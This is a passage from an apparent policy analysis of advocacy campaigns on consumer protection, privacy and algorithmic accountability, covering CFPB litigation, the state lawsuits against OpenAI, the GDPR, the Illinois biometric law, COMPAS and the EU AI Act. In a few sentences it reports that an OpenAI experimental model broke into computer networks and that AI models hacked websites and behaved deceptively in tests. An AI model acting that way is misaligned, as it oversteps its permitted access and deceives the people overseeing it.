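Courts have delayed the layoffs so far. The staff union sued, joined by advocacy groups including the National Consumer Law Center, and an appeals court blocked the cuts for now in June 2026. Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, presents the ruling as a win for the union. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts more emphasis on the judges sending the new plan to a lower court for review. The Bureau and the union then agreed to freeze layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until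 a new director is confirmed*). The president's nominee told senators he had an "open mind" about staffing, according to Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*.

The Bureau still has the legal powers Congress gave it in 2010, so a future president could revive it without a new law. Restoring its funding would be harder, because Congress lowered the cap on that funding by almost half in 2025. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts and litigation* (2026) calls that cut "a durable constraint". A future president also could not reopen the cases that the Bureau dismissed for good.

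| Campaign | Adoption | Strength of the text | Enforcement | Survival of a later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety law | Passed, 1966 | Strong, without criminal penalties | Yes | Yes |
| Financial Protection Bureau | Passed, 2010 | Strong, with an exemption for car dealers | Yes, until 2025 | Legal powers yes, most enforcement no |
| Consumer Protection Agency | Failed, 1978 | None | None | None |
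| Children's advertising rule | Failed, 1981 | None | None | None |

Wilson's point about the inertia of government programs held for the Bureau's statute and much less for its work.

### Agencies, technical standards and rights to sue

An agency is the easiest of the three to weaken without repealing a law. A new director can close examinations in weeks, and the people who would have benefited often never find out. But an agency can adapt to a new product without a new law, which matters in AI, so advocates who avoid agencies altogether give up an important advantage.

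The car standards lasted better. An administration that wants to remove a formal rule must repeat the rule-making process and give reasons that a court will accept, as the Reagan administration found out. The Bureau could withdraw its guidance documents more easily because they were never formal rules. Companies also lose interest in fighting a standard once they have redesigned their products and paid for new machinery. This effect would be weaker for AI, where a company could remove a safeguard with a software update. A standard can also become irrelevant when the technology changes, and AI models change much faster than cars.

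A right to sue doesn't depend on an agency's budget, so it appeals to advocates who expect a hostile president. Industry therefore attacks it directly. The 1966 car safety law explicitly preserved lawsuits by injured people, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal standard blocked a driver's claim that her car should have had an air bag. Many contracts also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule protecting group lawsuits against financial companies, and Congress overturned it within months. Advocates sometimes give up the right in negotiations, as the sponsors of California's privacy ballot measure largely did in 2018.

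The right to enforce consumer protection laws seems safer when many independent officials hold it. Most states passed broad laws against unfair and deceptive business practices in the 1960s and 1970s, and state attorneys general can enforce them regardless of who controls the federal government. The laws' vague wording helps them last because they can apply to products their drafters didn't foresee, such as chatbots.

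In this small set of cases, technical standards built into the product have survived best. But for AI, a general law that 50 attorneys general can enforce seems like the better choice, at least until someone writes a technical standard that won't be out of date in two years.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has already built protections for children into the product and wants industry-wide policies.

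The suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, so they depend largely on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT's safety. The states had just seen this approach work against Meta. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that New Mexico won a total of $942 million from Meta on a similar theory, and that Meta agreed in August to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. The eight states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, a demand more typical of AI safety groups.

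None of this is a new rule yet. OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects its product's output. If that argument succeeds, it could weaken consumer law against every AI company. Even a win against OpenAI might take years and bind only OpenAI, though Levy notes that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt the safety measures it had accepted.

### How far advocates drove the cases

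Advocates helped start the sequence of events. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that it advised their lawyers and helped publicize the case. Matthew Raine then testified in the Senate. Another advocacy group, the Tech Justice Law Project, had helped file the first lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The group says its work focused government attention on harmful chatbots.

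These groups are describing their own achievements, but some of the officials' documents and statements support their claims. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents. When the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test chatbots' effects on children, one commissioner opened a statement with Adam Raine's story.

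Shared wording is weaker evidence of influence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of posing as users' "fake friend". The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) had promoted a report called *Fake Friend*, for which its researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. They classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Bird's staff may have read the report, but the phrase is obvious enough that they could have arrived at it independently.

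The attorneys general had their own reasons to sue. Most states elect their attorney general, and the suits came less than three weeks before the midterm elections. Seven of the eight are Republicans, so support for these cases extends well beyond consumer groups' usual allies. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, argued that it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills had not received a committee vote. Six of the eight had also been among the 15 state attorneys general (2026) who wrote to OpenAI in August after one of its experimental models broke into several computer networks.

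Private lawyers with money at stake also played a part. Florida had sued OpenAI in June with help from Keller Postman, a firm that represents plaintiffs in mass lawsuits, according to the firm's announcement, *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The opening pages of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rely mostly on press articles and OpenAI's marketing, plus a study by broadcasters of errors in AI answers about the news.

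Without advocacy groups' involvement, some state would probably still have sued OpenAI by the end of 2026. Attorneys general already had the Meta cases as a model, and bereaved families could have found lawyers without a non-profit's help. Advocates more likely affected how soon the suits came and how much they focused on children.

Advocates seem to have played a smaller role in the FTC's subpoenas. The agency sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms that the investigation began in the summer. The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi describes them as one of several steps the Trump administration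 took after AI models hacked websites and behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's new group on superintelligence, so he probably didn't need an outside campaign to draw his attention to the subject.

Some of the advocates' earlier work may still have influenced the investigation. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, mentions that the agency also planned to look into chatbots' effects on children's mental health, the subject of its 2025 orders. But Deutscher also expects the FTC to scrutinize METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped OpenAI and Anthropic investigate their incidents. Safety advocates are unlikely to have asked for that.

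## Privacy campaigns in courts, parliaments and ballots

Privacy laws already restrict AI companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month while the company made changes. The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, when few legislators were thinking about chatbots. Advocates contributed to that law, to two EU court rulings on data transfers, and to state laws in California and Illinois. All of these are old enough to have faced a serious challenge.

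### Max Schrems and the transatlantic agreements

Companies may send personal data out of the EU only under a legal arrangement that keeps it protected. From 2000 the main arrangement for the United States was Safe Harbor, under which American companies promised to follow European principles. European data protection authorities protested against it but couldn't stop it, according to *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018).

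In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about its mass surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish data protection commissioner, who supervised Facebook's European headquarters, that Facebook was sending his data to the US, where the NSA could access it. The commissioner refused to investigate, classing the complaint as "frivolous or vexatious". Schrems challenged the refusal in an Irish court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret EU law. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, which more than 4,000 companies were using to transfer personal data from the EU to the US.

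The European Commission and the US government negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. Schrems revised his complaint, and in July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield as well, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge US surveillance. The Court left in place the standard contracts that many companies also use to transfer data, but companies had to check that the contracts gave enough protection.

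Courts suit an advocate with little money. Filing the complaint cost Schrems almost nothing, he didn't need to win any votes, and the rulings applied across the EU. But a court can annul an agreement but can't write a better one, and governments replaced both of the agreements that were annulled. In 2022 President Biden restricted surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. Biden probably wouldn't have done this without the rulings, so Schrems influenced US policy. He had much less influence on Facebook's data transfers. The Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion in May 2023 and ordered it to suspend the transfers, but a third agreement took effect that July, before Meta had to stop.

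In 2017 Schrems founded noyb (short for "none of your business"), a non-profit in Vienna. The GDPR lets such groups file complaints on people's behalf, and noyb filed its first four on May 25, 2018, the day the law took effect. It accused Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to consent. France's regulator fined Google €50 million within eight months. The Irish regulator took until January 2023 to fine Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram, and only after other European regulators had overruled its more lenient draft.

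### The challenge to the third agreement

The day after the Commission approved the current agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, the lawyer Etienne Wery predicted that the Court of Justice would probably annul it too (Wery, 2023, *Voici pourquoi le mécanisme de transfert des données vers les USA*). His forecast has not held up so far, since the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, upheld the agreement in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

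Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, brought that case and has appealed. The Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Schrems's team was drafting a separate challenge in August but had not filed it. Schrems plans to use *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC member without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the agreement, and the agreement explicitly refers to the FTC's independence. In July, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to review the agreement because of the Supreme Court's ruling.

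Officials overseeing the agreement on both sides said in November that they were confident in it. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission argued that the Supreme Court's decision mainly concerns the commercial side of the agreement, not government access to data. The distinction is reasonable, but the Commission also defended the two previous agreements, and both were annulled. On its own, that record would suggest that a third annulment is likely, but the General Court's ruling and the stronger US safeguards make it less so. The more than 3,700 participating organizations would still be unwise to treat the risk as small.

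### Lobbying against the GDPR

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. The draft required explicit consent for collecting data and let regulators fine companies up to 2% of their global income. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, compared the drafts with lobbyists' position papers and found that business groups had dominated the early consultations, but the Commission's draft was closer to what civil society wanted. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, attribute this to existing data protection institutions, which had strengthened privacy advocates inside the Commission.

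Those institutions came from an earlier victory, the EU's 1995 data protection law. Rossi, citing Abraham Newman, explains that national privacy regulators, which several countries had set up in the 1970s, secured the law by threatening to block data flows between member states.

Companies then concentrated on the European Parliament. Erika Mann, who led Facebook's lobbying team, had been a member for 15 years. The US ambassador to the EU warned that the law would slow transatlantic trade. By May 2013 the lead committee had received more than 3,000 amendments. Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the law, told *Le Monde* that companies had written over 80% of the amendment proposals from outside. Activists built a website, Lobbyplag, to show where members had copied lobbyists' wording.

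*Shifting battlegrounds* (2026), a computer analysis of every lobbying document from two consultations on the GDPR, found that firms first tried to influence what the law would cover and later dealt with other groups' more specific interests. An advocacy group that joins only at the later stage may be too late to influence the law's scope.

Industry's recorded statements are mostly warnings about costs, which reveal little about who it expected to win. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, complained in 2012 of "useless paper trails". Privacy advocates made clearer forecasts, but these were gloomy and seem to have underestimated the advocates' own influence. Jérémie Zimmermann of La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, said in January 2013 that US lobbying had been very effective and that the outcome was impossible to tell. On May 29 Albrecht worried that Parliament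 would end up only weakening existing law.

### Whether Snowden saved the law

The first Snowden stories appeared about a week later. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. The leaked documents named Google, Facebook and other companies as sources of NSA data, so the companies' alliance with the US government became an embarrassment. Conservative members of Parliament who had resisted the law began asking for a clause against NSA surveillance. That autumn, the lead committee approved a stronger text with a single vote against. Albrecht had not expected the committee to accept his strengthening amendments after only two hours. The full Parliament passed the text in March 2014 with 621 votes in favor.

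Laurer and Seidl reach a similar conclusion by mapping which participants took the same positions in public debate. They find that the disclosures changed the coalitions and "saved" the law from dilution by giving policymakers a reason to distance themselves from business.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The full Parliament never voted on the law before the disclosures, so nobody knows how much it would have weakened the text. Committees had issued opinions that reflected companies' preferences, but those were only advisory. In a thesis on the reform, Janciute gives more credit to Parliament's own political will to resist lobbying.

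Parliament also had to agree on the law with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Hildén found that public attention had little effect in the Council, and that the final GDPR resembled the Council's version more than Parliament's. Businesses therefore regained some of what they had lost. On fines, however, the final ceiling of 4% was closer to Parliament's 5% than to the Council's 2%.

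Without Snowden, the EU would probably still have passed a regulation, but a weaker one. Just before the disclosures, Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, had already promised not to go below the 1995 level of protection. The disclosures were about government spying, and without Reding, Albrecht and the privacy groups, they might have led only to hearings about the NSA. Reding linked the scandal to her law, and DigitalEurope's director general complained that she was "confusing matters" by doing so. The advocates and their government allies had a bill ready, as Elizabeth Warren had her proposal for a consumer agency ready when the banks failed.

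A forecaster in May 2013 could not have foreseen Snowden's leaks. But the EU took more than four years to pass the GDPR, and it was reasonable to expect some privacy scandal in that time.

### California's ballot threat

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for most of a 2018 ballot measure that would have let Californians find out what data a company held about them and stop the company from selling it. He spent more than $3 million and collected about 629,000 signatures, when he needed roughly 366,000. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had each given $200,000 to a committee opposing the measure. Facebook stopped funding the committee in April, shortly after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users.

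Mactaggart offered to withdraw his ballot measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the withdrawal deadline. Legislators wrote the California Consumer Privacy Act in about a week and passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it the same day. The law gave people a right to have their data deleted, which the measure had lacked, but let them sue only over data breaches.

The threat worked because it changed what companies would face if they refused to bargain. Let p be the chance that voters approve a measure, L_m what the measure would cost the industry, C the cost of campaigning against it, and L_s what a compromise statute would cost. The industry should prefer the statute if

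L_s < p × L_m + C

Suppose a ballot measure would cost companies $1 billion, has a 60% chance of passing, and would take $100 million to fight. Companies should accept any compromise statute that costs them less than $700 million. If the sponsor had only an ordinary bill that would also cost companies $1 billion, but had a 5% chance of passing and took $5 million to fight, that limit would fall to $55 million. The sponsor also has a reason to settle, since the measure might lose and a campaign costs money.

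Companies had another reason to prefer a statute. California's legislature can amend its own laws by ordinary majority, but it can't change a law that voters passed unless that law allows it. A company that expects to win amendments later can treat L_s as smaller than it looks.

The companies' public statements give little idea of what they expected voters to do, since their committee criticized the policy itself, calling the measure unworkable. The companies disliked the statute but did not mount a serious effort to stop it, which suggests that by June 2018 they thought Mactaggart had a good chance of winning.

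In 2019, industry groups backed a series of bills to narrow the law. Mactaggart responded with a second measure, Proposition 24, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It created a dedicated privacy agency and allows the legislature to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. Privacy advocates disagreed about Proposition 24. Common Sense Media supported it, the American Civil Liberties Union's California branches opposed it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side.

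Few advocacy groups can copy Mactaggart, because few have a founder who can pay to collect signatures for two ballot measures. The second measure mattered partly because it showed that he could, so companies that won concessions after a deal could no longer assume that the sponsor would not try again.

### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 with almost no public attention. Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and people worried that it might sell their prints. The American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois promoted a bill requiring companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. No legislator voted against it, and banks, which might have fought it, were exempt.

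The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that violates their rights under it for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Few people used it until 2015, when lawyers sued Facebook for suggesting names for faces in users' photographs. The case potentially covered about 6.9 million people, so damages could have reached nearly $7 billion even at $1,000 each. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook settled for $650 million, and a judge approved the deal in 2021. The American Civil Liberties Union also used the law against Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition system from billions of online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies across the United States.

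Facebook had not yet introduced automatic face tagging in 2008, so large technology companies had little reason to notice the bill. Anyone who noticed it could have correctly judged the advocates' chances of passing it and still badly underestimated what it would cost.

Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general sue, and none did until 2022. Meta then paid Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement. But Illinois, which lets individuals sue, had earlier cases and many more of them.

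The right to sue also drew the main opposition to the Illinois law. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that a company could owe damages for every scan. By its own estimate, the hamburger chain White Castle faced more than $17 billion in claims from its employees under that rule. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company. The law still requires consent and still lets people sue.

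### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

| Law | Adopted | Early major penalty or settlement | Later challenge | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 2016 | Google, €50 million (2019) | Digital Omnibus, 2025 | In force, changes under negotiation |
| California privacy law | 2018 | Sephora, $1.2 million (2022) | Industry-backed bills, 2019 | In force, stronger since 2020 |
| Illinois biometric law | 2008 | Facebook, $650 million (2021) | Limit on damages, 2024 | In force with lower damages |

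California's penalties have been tiny compared with those of the other two. Its privacy agency also cut back its draft rules on automated decisions in 2025, after companies and the governor objected. European regulators had imposed almost €6 billion in fines by early 2025, but noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases before them ended in a fine. That figure understates enforcement somewhat, since regulators can settle small complaints without a fine. noyb's four-and-a-half-year wait for a decision on Facebook is harder to excuse.

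In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and, separately, the EU AI Act. Supporters said it would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The change that worried regulators most would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so some information would fall outside the law even if someone could use it to identify a person.

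Member states rejected that change and kept the existing definition in the position they agreed on October 21, 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position also allows some use of sensitive data for training AI models, with safeguards, and clarifies the legal grounds for using personal data in training. Rudl's (2026) article in the German digital rights outlet netzpolitik.org was headlined *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), and noyb's *AI* (2026) called the result "digital expropriation". The Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, had the opposite complaint in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, that the Council was retreating from simplification.

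The privacy regulators had formally opposed the narrower definition, and White reports that their opinion supported the governments' thinking. Advocates also campaigned against it, but it is hard to tell how much they added. The GDPR strengthened those regulators and gave them a joint board, so the law helped create some of its own defenders. The regulators have been less successful on AI training, where governments want European companies to catch up.

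Parliament still has to settle its position before it can negotiate with the Council. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists two other simplification packages among the main votes of the late-November session, but not this one. The first serious attempt to weaken the GDPR has partly succeeded so far, and the final result is not yet known.

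### No federal privacy law

The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved a bipartisan bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. A second attempt failed in 2024. Both bills would have overridden many state laws, and David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, said that opposition from lawmakers in California and other states contributed to the failures (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). California's law thus gave some members of Congress a reason to oppose the federal bills.

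House Republicans introduced another bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes it as a proposed American alternative to Europe's rules. At the June hearing, supporters called the bill a sensible extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said it favored companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, called the chance of a comprehensive law by the end of the year "vanishingly small".

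Meanwhile, states keep passing privacy laws. Quinlan lists new ones in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama that take effect in 2027, and a broader one in Vermont that takes effect in 2028. However, the number of state laws overstates advocates' success, because companies have learned to promote mild versions. Virginia's 2021 law, which other states have copied, began as a draft from an Amazon lobbyist and gives individuals no right to sue. Companies can cite such laws as the model for a federal standard that would replace the stricter rules in California and Illinois, without winning in either state.

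## Algorithmic accountability campaigns and the gap between law and enforcement

People often don't know that software helped decide whether they got bail, a job or an apartment, so they rarely complain about it. Journalists and researchers made up for this by testing the software themselves, and advocates used the results to win bans, a court ruling and several laws. Legislators have since postponed or rewritten some of those laws, and authorities have done little to enforce others.

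### A criminal risk score

In May 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

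Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both sides were largely right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with an equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program wrongly flags. PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the program misses. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% for two groups, but 50% of the first group reoffends and 40% of the second. The program will then wrongly flag 40% of the first group's non-reoffenders and about 27% of the second's. If the groups' reoffending rates differ, no adjustment can equalize PPV, FNR and FPR unless the program makes no errors.

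Advocates found it hard to ask for a fair version of the program because they first had to choose a definition of fairness. Many instead asked courts to stop using such tools. In 2018, more than 100 civil rights and digital rights groups opposed using them to decide who stays in jail before trial.

Courts have mostly kept using risk scores. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could use COMPAS, but only with written warnings about its limits, and not as the deciding factor. The court cited ProPublica's article, which came out after the case had reached the court. Californians voted in 2020 against replacing cash bail with risk assessments. Human Rights Watch opposed the change, but so did the bail bond industry, which had forced the vote to protect its business.

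Courts still use COMPAS. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) notes that several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn risk scores, but that no body monitors the scores across states or systematically investigates their errors. Rost regards this as an institutional failure, because any competent statistician could check COMPAS if the law made the company disclose how it works.

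### Face recognition audits and bans

In February 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

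The audit tested programs that guess gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a police database, so its findings might not apply to policing. In 2019, the US government's standards institute tested matching programs and found that many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the gender test. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to about 17%. Amazon, which the original audit had not covered, had an error rate of about 31%. The comparison suggests that public criticism made the named companies improve, although Amazon may have been behind for other reasons. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the general face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped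 selling the technology to US police. The protests probably determined the timing, since the companies had already known about the audit for two years.

Police could still buy face recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, and advocates wanted binding rules. San Francisco became the first US city to ban police face recognition in May 2019, and more than a dozen others followed. Several governments later loosened their restrictions or let them lapse as concern about crime grew. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 and loosened it in 2022. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval to use face recognition, and the legislature gave it a year later. California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire.

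Where bans stayed in force, some officers found ways around them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police departments to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras for two years, despite the limits in the city's 2022 ordinance.

States have been reluctant to adopt new limits on police surveillance. Colorado's legislature considered three bills in 2026 that would have restricted police access to potentially identifying data, but postponed all three indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

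A narrower agreement in Detroit may be easier to enforce than a ban. Police there arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face recognition match, and the American Civil Liberties Union helped him sue. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can keep using the technology but may not arrest someone solely because of its results. For four years, Williams's lawyers can ask a court to enforce the terms if the department violates them.

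### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) in poorer neighborhoods to flag people who might be committing fraud, based on combined records of taxes, benefits, housing and other matters. Privacy and human rights groups sued, together with the country's largest trade union and two well-known writers. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government disclosed so little that nobody could check how the model worked. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI.

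The ruling left the government free to analyze data for fraud under a law with better safeguards. Ministers were already preparing a broader data-sharing law, which critics called "Super SyRI". In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet resigned over a separate scandal in which the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model. The Senate still approved an amended version of the data-sharing law in 2024, and it took effect in 2025. Like Max Schrems, the groups that fought SyRI won their case outright and then faced a replacement written by the losing side.

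### What civil society won in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly regulated developers and gave the people affected by AI almost no rights. The Brussels network European Digital Rights and more than 100 other groups published joint demands that November. The coalition later grew to 150 groups, according to CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organizations.

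| Demand | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Ban face recognition in public places | Bans live use by police, except for certain searches, threats and serious crimes; allows later searches of recordings under conditions |
| Ban predictive policing | Bans predictions about a person based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
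| Ban harmful uses in migration control | No specific ban |
| Require assessments of effects on fundamental rights | Required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers |
| Stop developers from exempting themselves from the high-risk rules | Lets developers exempt some systems that do narrow tasks |

The Commission's draft already restricted live face recognition by police, with exceptions, so some limits would have existed without the coalition. But the draft did not ban emotion recognition or require an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The European Parliament added both measures after the coalition had campaigned for them, so these are the most plausible examples of its influence.

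In June 2023 Parliament also voted for a complete ban on live face recognition in public, but the member states' governments insisted on exceptions. On this issue the advocates' strongest opponents were interior ministries and police forces rather than AI companies, and theories about business power are of little use in working out how to beat them. CIVICUS regards the Act's broad exceptions for defense, law enforcement and migration as major loopholes.

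Fenner found that rights groups and groups focused on extreme risk disagreed about what made AI dangerous. Some of their demands still overlapped. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the final text includes a chapter on these models.

The two kinds of group may have very different access to money. Disha Verma, a program manager who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that funders readily pay for work on safety institutes and guardrails, but that "people cut you out" for asking whether police or welfare offices need AI at all. This is one person's experience. In CIVICUS's survey of civil society organizations around the world, only 17% said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated.

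### The delay to the AI Act

The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Its rules for high-risk systems, which cover areas such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to start in August 2026. These rules depended on detailed technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

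The AI part of the Digital Omnibus therefore postponed the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendments leave AI in machinery to separate product safety rules. They also ban "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament approved the amendments in a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The member states approved them by the end of June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

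CIVICUS attributes the Commission's proposal to pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration. The missing standards were also a problem, since companies would have had to follow rules whose details nobody had written. But the Commission could have published interim guidance instead, and lobbying probably influenced its choice.

The delay has hurt rights groups most. The fundamental rights assessments are among the postponed duties, so no organization has had to carry one out under the Act. The chapter on general-purpose models, which mattered most to safety groups, has applied since August 2025. Companies can use a code of practice to comply with that chapter, so it did not have to wait for the standards, and its earlier start doesn't necessarily mean safety groups were more influential.

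Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only given itself more time. This offers advocates some comfort because the main duties are still in the law, but another delay is quite possible if the remaining standards are late again. The prohibitions have survived this first attempt to weaken the Act, but the outcome for the high-risk rules is not yet known.

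### New York City's hiring law

New York City was early to require audits of hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, which lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025). Employers must also post a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

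In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. A job applicant can't tell whether an employer without an audit uses no such software, uses it in a way the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

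Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. A published audit that shows poor results for Black applicants could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. A cautious company lawyer might well advise keeping a manager involved in every decision and not publishing an audit.

A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and that it received two in the first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

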